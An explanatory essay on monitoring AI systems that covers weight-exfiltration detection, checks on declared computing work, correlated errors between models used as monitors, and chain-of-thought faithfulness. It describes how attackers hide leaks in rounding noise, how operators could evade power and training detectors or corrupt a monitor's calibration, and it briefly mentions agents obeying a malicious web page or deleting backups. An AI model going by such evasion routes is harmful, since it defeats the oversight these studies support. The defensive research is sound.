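An attacker who steals a model's weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) built a test that accumulates evidence across answers. Across four models, they found harmless mismatches in 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens. Because an answer contains hundreds of tokens, between 41.2 and 87.2 per cent of answers had at least one. A monitor that tripped on any mismatch would stop an uncompromised server within a few answers.

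Mismatches are more informative where the winning token had a clear lead. On healthy servers, 10 to 40 per cent of tokens mismatched where the lead was smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent where it was widest. The test therefore checks whether an answer contains a mismatch at a position where the lead exceeded a set threshold. The team first ran healthy traffic to measure how often this happens without an attack, and took a cautious upper estimate of that rate, q.

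After each answer, the test multiplies its running evidence M by a factor:

M_new = M_old × [1 + λ(A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. M starts at 1. λ (lambda) works like the size of a bet that the next answer will contain such a mismatch.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A mismatch multiplies M by 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and an answer without one multiplies it by 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. On a healthy server where 10 per cent of answers contain such mismatches, the average factor is

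0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the bet makes no profit on average. If an attack raises the share to 60 per cent, the average factor is 3.5, and in a long run M roughly doubles with each answer.

The test sets λ for each answer using only the earlier answers. If the mismatch rate so far has not exceeded q, λ is zero and M does not change. The team ran seven versions with different minimum margins and averaged their values of M, so they did not have to guess which margin an attack would affect.

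### A false-alarm limit with no expiry date

The test raises an alarm when M reaches 200. A gambling example shows why false alarms are rare. If 1,000 gamblers each start with £1 and play a game that gives them no advantage, on average they can't finish with more than £1,000 between them. If more than five typically reached £200 and stopped, those gamblers alone would have more than £1,000. The chance that any one gambler ever reaches £200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, however long the game lasts. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

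For the monitor, this gives a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The team allowed another 0.5 per cent for the possibility that its estimate of q was too low. The total of 1 per cent covers the monitor's whole life, not each check. By contrast, an ordinary threshold on noisy readings or a cumulative sum with a fixed limit will usually trip falsely if it runs for long enough.

The guarantee holds only if the prompts, model, chips and software stay as they were during calibration, and if the server was uncompromised at the time. New chips that round differently could raise the rate of harmless mismatches above q and cause a false alarm, so installing them would require recalibration. If an intruder were already present during recalibration, the leak would be treated as normal.

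### What the sequential test caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two simulated attackers. Only the better-informed one knew the seed, and it could keep its leak within the normal pattern of harmless mismatches. For each case, the team assembled 1,000 streams of 250 answers. The last column shows the share of streams in which the test detected the better-informed attacker at three rates of leakage, from slowest to fastest.

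| Model | Healthy answers with a mismatch | Median answers before alarm, weaker attack | Better-informed attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 6 | 0%, 45.9%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The test detected the weaker attack in every stream and raised no false alarms on healthy ones. The streams reuse the same 250 answers in different combinations, so 1,000 of them are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. The mathematical limit is a better reason to expect few false alarms than this result.

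Against the better-informed attacker, the test did poorly on two of the four models, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These had three to four times as many mismatched tokens as the other two, and more mismatches at wide margins. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only a few of their many internal sub-networks. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a small rounding error might send a token to different sub-networks and so grow into a larger error, but this is only a hypothesis, since the four models differ in other ways too.

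The leaks that escaped detection were slow, so replay protects a large file better than a small secret. At the fastest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.03 bits per token, 250 answers would carry roughly 2,100 bits, which is a negligible part of a terabyte model but enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys.

The attacks in these streams also began with the first answer, which favours the test. Its formula sets the bet from the mismatch rate over all previous answers, so a long healthy history makes it slow to react. For example, a server might have given 10,000 healthy answers, 5 per cent of them with a relevant mismatch, with q again at 0.1. If an attack then raised the mismatch rate to 60 per cent, the overall rate would take about 1,000 more answers to pass q, and only then would the betting start. Operators could restart the test every day, but each restart would add a false-alarm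 risk of up to 0.5 per cent, or nearly two false alarms a year at most.

### The earlier rule in the same trial

Rinberg and colleagues sorted tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous classes. A dangerous token was both improbable given the seed and low in the model's ranking of candidates. They let each company decide how many dangerous tokens should trigger an alarm. For their comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the strictest policy, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token.

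In the test with the weaker attack, the rule raised an alarm in every healthy stream and in no attacked one. The attacker's tokens ranked too high to count as dangerous, while rounding errors occasionally produced a token that met both conditions. With the better-informed attacker, the rule raised alarms in 63 to 100 per cent of attacked streams, but also in at least 98 per cent of healthy ones.

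Much of this failure comes from stopping at a single dangerous token. Even if only 0.01 per cent of healthy tokens look dangerous, a stream of 70,000 will contain about seven. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but no threshold could have detected an attack that produced fewer dangerous tokens than healthy traffic does. The original limit on hidden data does not depend on the threshold, because it also counts suspicious tokens as possible carriers of that data.

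### Making the machines agree exactly

The better-informed attacker hides in the rounding noise, so reducing that noise would leave less room to hide. Engineers can reduce it by making the chips add numbers in a fixed order regardless of the batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output matched to the last bit in 10,000 runs on two separate machines with the same type of chip. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text quickly in the usual way, then replays its recent tokens with the additions in a fixed order and takes back any tokens that differ.

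If healthy outputs always match exactly, the monitor can trip on a single mismatch without a statistical test. A residual-current device has to tolerate small differences because household circuits always leak some current. Exact matching requires strict control of the hardware. When *EigenAI* compared two generations of chip, the logits differed by about one part in ten million, and the system uses a separate group of checking machines for each chip type.

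Matching the machines so closely also raises the risk of a common-cause failure, such as a bug in their shared software. A replay on different software might expose the bug, but it would bring back some of the rounding noise. A company could use identical machines to look for intruders and an occasional replay on different software to look for bugs.

Either kind of replay requires the model's weights. Customers can therefore check a company that serves a model with public weights, but if the weights are secret, they must rely on the model's owner or on an inspector with access.

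### Misbehaviour that both runs reproduce

Replay tests whether a server ran the model faithfully, not whether the model behaved well. In a footnote, Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme offers no defence if revealing its own weights is the model's intended behaviour. The trusted machine would produce the same tokens, so the comparison would show no difference. Similarly, a residual-current device does not detect a shock from line to neutral, because the currents in the two wires stay equal.

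The cause can be in the input as well as in the model's training. If an agent reads a web page with malicious instructions and obeys them, the page becomes part of the recorded input, so the replayed model reads and obeys the same instructions.

An AI agent acts by writing commands, which also consist of tokens. If an agent deletes a company's backups because its model wrongly treated them as an obstacle, the trusted machine will produce the same deletion command.

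## Measurement studies of declared computing work, power use and network traffic

An inspector can use replay to check an answer only if somebody recorded it. An operator could run a second job on the same machines without recording it, and the recorded answers would still match when replayed. To find such a job, the inspector has to compare the total work the machines did with the total the operator declared.

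Most research on declared totals for computing work, power use and network traffic concerns treaties, because governments that agreed to limit AI training would want to check on one another. An early paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), proposed that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in memory, and that companies keep records showing how their training had produced those weights. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

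*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. A fourth relies on security features inside the chips. The other two, network taps and physical sensors such as power meters, are outside the chips and produce totals that an inspector can compare with a declaration. Baker and colleagues warn that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

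| Measured total | Declared total | Why they should match | Who could upset the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes leaving, from a tap on the outgoing cables | Bytes in the log of responses | Bookkeeping: software should log every response | Anyone who can edit the log or bypass the tap |
| Chip-hours, from a count of running chips | Chip-hours the declared jobs should take | Bookkeeping for the count, an estimate for the jobs | The operator, by running declared jobs faster than it admits |
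| Energy, from a meter on the power feed | Energy the declared jobs should need | An estimate | The operator, by making declared jobs cheaper to run or using an unmetered supply |

Physics guarantees none of these matches, only the balance between electricity in and heat out, which is useless as a trigger.

### Bytes on the cable and bytes in the log

If software logs every response in full, a tap on the outgoing cable should count the same number of bytes as the log, plus protocol overhead, even though data is not conserved the way electric charge is.

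Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that services that send answers one token at a time use about 200 bytes of packaging per token. A token of English text takes up roughly 4 bytes, so a 2 per cent error in an inspector's allowance for packaging would be as large as the text.

Comparing totals would also fail to detect a thief who replaced part of a logged response with stolen data of the same length. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose comparing content. Their gateway device would compute a hash of all traffic entering and leaving the data centre, a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator would keep the data. Later, the inspector would pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking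 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

A sender can also hide a message in the spare fields of a network packet or in the timing between packets, so the device would rewrite those fields and change the timing. An optical splitter would copy everything sent to the inspector, so that the operator could confirm that only hashes leave. Neither side would need to trust a processor supplied by the other.

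This device is still a design, and its accuracy has not been measured. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. The device would make it harder to smuggle out the results of hidden computing work, but it would not detect that work while the results stayed in the building.

### A limit on outgoing traffic

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold the company's model weights. Because a large model's weights fill a very large file, a slow connection gives staff more time to notice a theft. Anthropic called this first version of the controls preliminary. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May 2025.

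Like a fuse, a cap on outgoing data compares one flow with a fixed limit. Suppose a service sends customers 1 terabyte a day and its cap is 1.5 terabytes. A thief could send out half a terabyte a day without exceeding the cap, and would have a one-terabyte model in two days. If the company instead compared bytes sent with bytes logged, and the comparison was accurate to 1 per cent, the thief could send only 10 gigabytes a day undetected, and would need 100 days to steal the model.

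The cap doesn't depend on the log, so an intruder who defeats the comparison by adding false entries to the log still can't exceed the cap. A company would do well to use both the cap and the comparison.

### Chip-hours and the jobs that explain them

An operator that runs 1,000 chips for 100 hours has 100,000 chip-hours to account for. Baker and colleagues suggest counting these with electricity meters on the supply to each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident seals.

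The declared side is harder to work out, because the size of a job determines the number of calculations, not the number of hours. One of their methods converts between the two:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. An operator with 100,000 chip-hours available might declare jobs that would take 40,000 chip-hours at peak speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, those jobs would use all 100,000. But if the operator's engineers secretly achieved 50 per cent, the jobs would take only 80,000, leaving 20,000 for undeclared work.

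Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume declared jobs ran efficiently. An honest operator with slow software would then be unable to account for all its computing hours, the equivalent of a false trip. The researchers suggest that inspectors could help such operators improve their software.

An operator might also declare a job that never ran and use the declared computing time for another. To catch this, inspectors could recompute random segments of a declared training run, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking whether they arrive at the next. This check can fail if the operator writes dishonest code, such as a "training" program that copies in finished weights hidden in its data. Researchers have proposed further tests against such tricks, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which would be enough.

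### How much computing a joule can hide

Every calculation uses energy, so hidden work should raise the electricity bill. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work a meter could rule out. They start from

P = rF + P₀

where P is the power drawn, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as cooling and idling. The meter gives only P. The operator can change both r and P₀, so the same reading could mean a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

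Their measurements on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, show how widely r varies. Operations on 32-bit numbers used up to 19.5 picojoules each, while operations on 8-bit zeros used 0.79. Even within one 16-bit format, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, mostly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others.

A dishonest operator could run its declared work on cheap numbers, let the inspector suppose that they were expensive, and spend the saved energy on hidden work. The most hidden work that could escape detection is

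[(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible costs of a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one. The spare overhead energy is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible values for everything else. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

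In the worst case, declared 16-bit work fills 42 per cent of the machine's time, and the other 58 per cent can go to hidden 8-bit work, which the chip can run twice as fast. The hidden operations then total 1.16 times the number of 16-bit operations the machine could do in the whole period, so the meter rules out very little. This figure is an upper bound, because it assumes the value most favourable to the cheat for every quantity at once. When Kimpson and colleagues built real pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same energy, the cheating runs hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

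An inspector could rerun the declared work on their own chips to estimate the resources it should use, which would lower the bound to 0.34. This works only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and nobody has a usable way to check that from outside. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1.

The study's lowest figure, 0.059, also assumes that the hidden work resembles two language-model computations the team measured, which used about five times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros. This assumption is reasonable, since multiplying zeros achieves nothing, but other useful work might use less energy than those two computations. The measurements cover one model of chip and come from its built-in energy counter, not an external meter. Nobody has extended the calculation to a whole site.

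### A 10 MW site with 0.3 MW unexplained

Suppose an operator declares jobs estimated to need 10 MW, including cooling, and a trustworthy meter reads 10.3 MW. The declared jobs really ran, and the estimate is accurate to within 5 per cent, so they may have needed anything from 9.5 to 10.5 MW. The threshold is therefore 10.5 MW, and the reading does not trip the shutdown.

The site may have nothing to hide, because the jobs might have needed the full 10.3 MW. If they needed only 9.5 MW, the unrecorded work could be using

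10.3 − 9.5 = 0.8 MW

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume that an accelerator board, which carries one AI chip, draws up to 850 W for its work and 250 W for overhead. If each board draws the full 1.1 kW, a hidden 0.8 MW would run about 730 boards, or 8 per cent of the roughly 9,100 that 10 MW could supply. If the declared 10 MW already covers the overhead of boards that are supposed to be idle, hidden work on those boards needs only another 850 W each, so 0.8 MW would run about 940.

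Whether 730 hidden boards matter depends on the danger being guarded against. A former US rule required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each board performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 730 boards would need about eleven years to reach that number. At a 1,000 MW site with the same percentages, the hidden boards would need 40 days. But 730 boards are enough for smaller jobs, such as running unrecorded copies of an AI agent.

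Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent would trip the monitor at 10.2 MW, but it would also stop an honest site whose jobs needed 10.3 MW. The inspector needs a better estimate of what the jobs require, and even an uncertainty of 5 per cent is optimistic. The A100's range for 16-bit operations is 33 per cent either side of its midpoint. If the whole estimate were that uncertain, the jobs might have needed only 6.7 MW, and a reading of 10.3 MW could include 3.6 MW of undeclared use.

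### Recognising training by its rhythm

The pattern of power use over time may also reveal what kind of work is running. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference (using a trained model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that were new to the program. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

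The researchers then disguised the training. The disguise that mixed small updates into long stretches of inference was the hardest to detect, and the program caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A rule designed to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that detects hidden training without a probe, using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method was 98.2 per cent accurate on average but 43 per cent accurate against the disguise that was hardest to detect. They also point out that the operator's own software collects these readings, so a dishonest operator could substitute readings recorded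 during a permitted job.

The evidence for whole sites comes only from simulation. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulated readings, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Varying the amount of work in each cycle hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, though a day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

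Inspectors could also look for the large number of chips that training needs. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of this method as low because an operator could split one large job into many innocent-looking small ones.

All these methods rely on signs of training, so their designers have to know what training looks like and anticipate how people will disguise it, whereas engineers can design an RCD without such knowledge of faults.

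### Comparing a chip's current with its declaration

Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) came closer to a residual-current device by looking for any departure from the declared work. A statistical model learned the current patterns of one H200 GPU while it was idle, reading prompts or generating text, but was given no examples of the GPU training an AI model. It then scored each five-second stretch of current by how much it differed from those patterns, and an alarm started when the scores for three out of five overlapping stretches exceeded a threshold.

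The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of text generation. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

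At the same rate, a 10 MW site with 9,100 boards would have about 1,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain, because the chip was busy for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The experiment also used one small AI model, and a commercial operator would have many more kinds of work to declare. Permitted work still set off the alarm if it was missing from the recordings.

An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, just as an RCD trips on leakage current without identifying the cause. Ordinary scientific calculations set off the alarm as readily as training did, and so did a training run that discarded everything it learned.

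The weak point is that the inspector has to record normal work on the operator's chips. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the calibration recordings exceeded it. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches used for calibration raised the threshold enough to hide the most difficult training run completely. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong.

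Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with known training runs. But the corrupted monitor still detected training that was run openly more than 99 per cent of the time, so it would usually pass this test, just as many of the faulty Danish RCDs tripped when their test buttons were pressed. An inspector needs a test workload that resembles permitted work as closely as the hidden work does.

### From an alarm to a pause

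None of these studies connects its alarm to a shutdown switch. Baker and colleagues describe steps for handling unclear evidence, starting with a request for an explanation, followed by a closer investigation of the site. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its AI clusters while they investigate. This would stop any violation on those machines, but the economic cost could be high.

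Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that would slow down unless they regularly received confirmation that their operator was following the rules. That would make the response automatic, but whoever controlled the confirmations could also use them to disable a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Harm done by declared work

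Like replay, these checks do not detect harm done through work the operator has declared. If a customer uses a declared chatbot to plan a burglary, the bytes, chip-hours and energy still match the declaration.

Baker and colleagues treat detecting such harm as a separate task, in which inspectors would test the declared models, data and code for dangerous properties. Someone would have to decide in advance which properties are dangerous.

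## Experiments comparing two models, or a model's words with its actions

Checks on declared work can confirm that a chatbot ran as its operator said, but they cannot distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one. To do that, a monitor has to compare channels that carry meaning, such as two models' answers to the same question, or a model's account of its work and the work itself. No physical law makes these channels equal, so only experiments can show how often they differ when nothing is wrong and how often they agree when something is.

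### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the late 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program for the same task and a computer compares the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, the surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Swedish railways also compared the outputs of two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the outputs differed.

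The benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a missile-defence program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the problem with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more. A carefully checked 28th program provided the correct answers.

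Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The common faults appeared at both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one student forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

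### A dispute over what counts as a failure

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the results. They found no evidence that the critics' own experiments had tested whether programs fail independently. In the experiments for which the critics had published failure rates, their programs had failed more often than the students' programs. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also tested 20 programs and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

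Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a set of programs gives a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. That is true of a flight computer, which must keep working. Joseph's objection has more force for a shutdown trigger where stopping is safe, because two different wrong answers are enough to trip it. The number of coincident failures is therefore an upper limit on the faults that a comparison would miss.

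Knight and Leveson concluded that predictions based on independence could be far too optimistic, not that the method was useless. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability such software needs. Critical aircraft systems are usually required to fail at most once in a billion hours, and running one copy for that long would take about 114,000 years.

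### The same problem, given to AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the missile-defence problem to AI agents that write software. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

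Most of the failing programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification required each program to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Using a different agent or programming language didn't reliably prevent this mistake. Of the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, there were 121 in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If they also gave the same wrong outputs, comparing them would reveal none of their failures.

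Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, pairs matched 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing among them would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, pairs matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

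Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for company, size and design. Buying the second model from a competitor is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, especially if both models are accurate.

Some of the overlap comes from the questions. The models may all choose the same plausible wrong option, and sometimes the answer key is wrong, so models that all answered correctly seem to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question whose answer key listed B, although all four models chose D. Its sample of shared wrong answers was small, but the models from both companies tended to give those answers consistently when asked again, so repeating the question would not have exposed the errors.

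High accuracy also creates agreement by itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by starting from an older measure:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they do so on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigns to each option.

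By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The team also had models grade other models' answers. The grading models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the team controlled for accuracy. A monitor that resembles the model it checks is therefore likely to miss some of that model's mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts. Across 568 predictions, the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

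### What a second opinion misses

Suppose an AI agent decides 10,000 times whether a payment is allowed, and gets 1 per cent of the decisions wrong. A second model, which also errs 1 per cent of the time, makes the same decisions, and any disagreement trips the trigger. The share of the agent's errors that the second model repeats is

p + φ(1 − p)

where p is the error rate and φ (phi) is the correlation between the two models' errors. If the errors are independent, φ is zero, the second model repeats one of the agent's 100 errors, and the comparison reveals the other 99.

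A realistic φ is 0.39, the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured among nine models from seven families. With that value, the second model would repeat 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.99, or about 40 per cent, of the agent's errors. The comparison would reveal 60 errors and miss 40 instead of one. The second model would also make about 60 errors where the agent was right, so half of the 120 trips would be false. Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of their questions, and the correlation may differ for rarer errors.

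Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models. With nine models and φ at 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. However many models joined the panel, it could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the newcomers made different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts another panel of ten models at 3.5 effective votes. Its models still shared errors when they came from different families or received differently worded instructions.

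Kohli asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items, they all gave the same wrong answer. The totals imply that on the other 22 their wrong answers differed, so comparing them would have revealed a disagreement.

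A trigger that tripped whenever any model dissented would have gone off on 681 of the 1,000 items. It would have caught 251 of the 280 wrong majority answers but also stopped 430 right ones. A third of the items were those people disagreed on most, so routine work might cause fewer false trips.

### Questions with many ways to be wrong

Agreement between models is better evidence that an answer is right when models that get it wrong tend to give different wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem separately and recorded how often all four gave the same wrong answer.

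| Type of question | Number of questions | Unanimous wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (AIME) | 60 | 0% |
| Mixed competition maths (MATH-500) | 500 | 0.4% |
| Primary-school maths (GSM8K) | 1,319 | 1.4% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 198 | 3.0% |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 674 | 4.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 1,000 | 14.3% |

Liu describes the rate as near zero for competition maths and higher for science, but the olympiad problems don't fit this pattern. The clearest contrast is with the multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, where a model that answers wrongly has at most nine wrong options. A wrong calculation can produce almost any number, so two models that both make a mistake will seldom get the same one.

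Yes-or-no questions are the worst kind for this comparison, because two wrong answers always match. In the payment example, the monitor would do better to ask each model for the amount owed and the account to pay. If the agent misread an invoice, the error would then go unnoticed only if the second model made exactly the same mistake.

Designers can also look for models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for them by compressing pairs of models' answers together, as a computer does when it makes a zip file. Two texts take up less space together when they share more patterns. After allowing for the characters used, they ranked the pairs of models by how much structure they shared. On a measure of shared failure where zero means no more than chance, the most similar pairs scored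 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Similarity of meaning showed almost no such difference. The overall relationship was modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would produce.

Another method is to have the two channels use different languages. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated a plain-English description of a program into formal logic twice. When both translations were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2 per cent of the time if they were in the same formal language, and 21.9 per cent if they were in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. The method reduced shared errors, but many remained.

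### Two good answers can differ

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends treating disagreement between models as a reason to look closer, not as proof of a fault, because several outputs may satisfy the same request. Two models summarising the same report, for example, will choose different words and probably different points. The paper also treats agreement as only weak evidence of correctness, since models share training data. In one of its projects, which involved translating software, an error had passed every check. The team found it only when they tried a second model to save money and the two models disagreed.

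A monitor can register fewer harmless disagreements by comparing what the answers do instead of how they are worded. Two programs that sort a list may have no line in common, but they should return the same list. This works for calculations and many programs, but not for advice, where there may be no agreed test of whether two answers are equivalent.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has the second model read the first model's answer, without writing its own, and measures how improbable the words are under the second model. A good answer may still score as plausible even if it differs from the one the second model would have written. The method can catch errors that the first model makes with high confidence, which a check of that model's own confidence would miss. But if both models have learned the same falsehood, neither will assign the answer a low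 probability.

These limits favour narrow comparisons for a trigger that stops something. Two models asked to write essays on a company's strategy will nearly always differ, so their disagreement is useless as a signal. But the question of whether a command deletes a customer's only backup has a definite answer, so a disagreement about it may justify a pause.

### Safety methods that fail together

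A company is unlikely to rely on a comparison alone. It will also train its models to behave well, hoping that one safeguard will work when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether seven techniques can back each other up in this way, including training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and debates between AIs judged by a human. Their study is a theoretical analysis, not an experiment.

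Dung and Mai begin with ten protections, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the same conditions defeat all of them, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, and the extra nine add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare the techniques against seven general ways of failing, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities and safety that costs more than developers will pay. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses but differ enough for some to be worth adding.

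Dung and Mai left monitoring out of their analysis and call it promising because it differs so much from the training methods they studied. A shutdown trigger might therefore fail for different reasons than those methods do. But if the trigger compares two models trained on human ratings, and the raters consistently overlooked some kind of harm, both models may approve it.

### Whether written reasoning mentions the hint

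A monitor can also check a single model by comparing its behaviour with what it writes about that behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning reliably showed what drove the answer, a reader could spot a bad motive before any harm was done.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. An influence that the reasoning leaves out is a residual between the model's reasoning and its answer.

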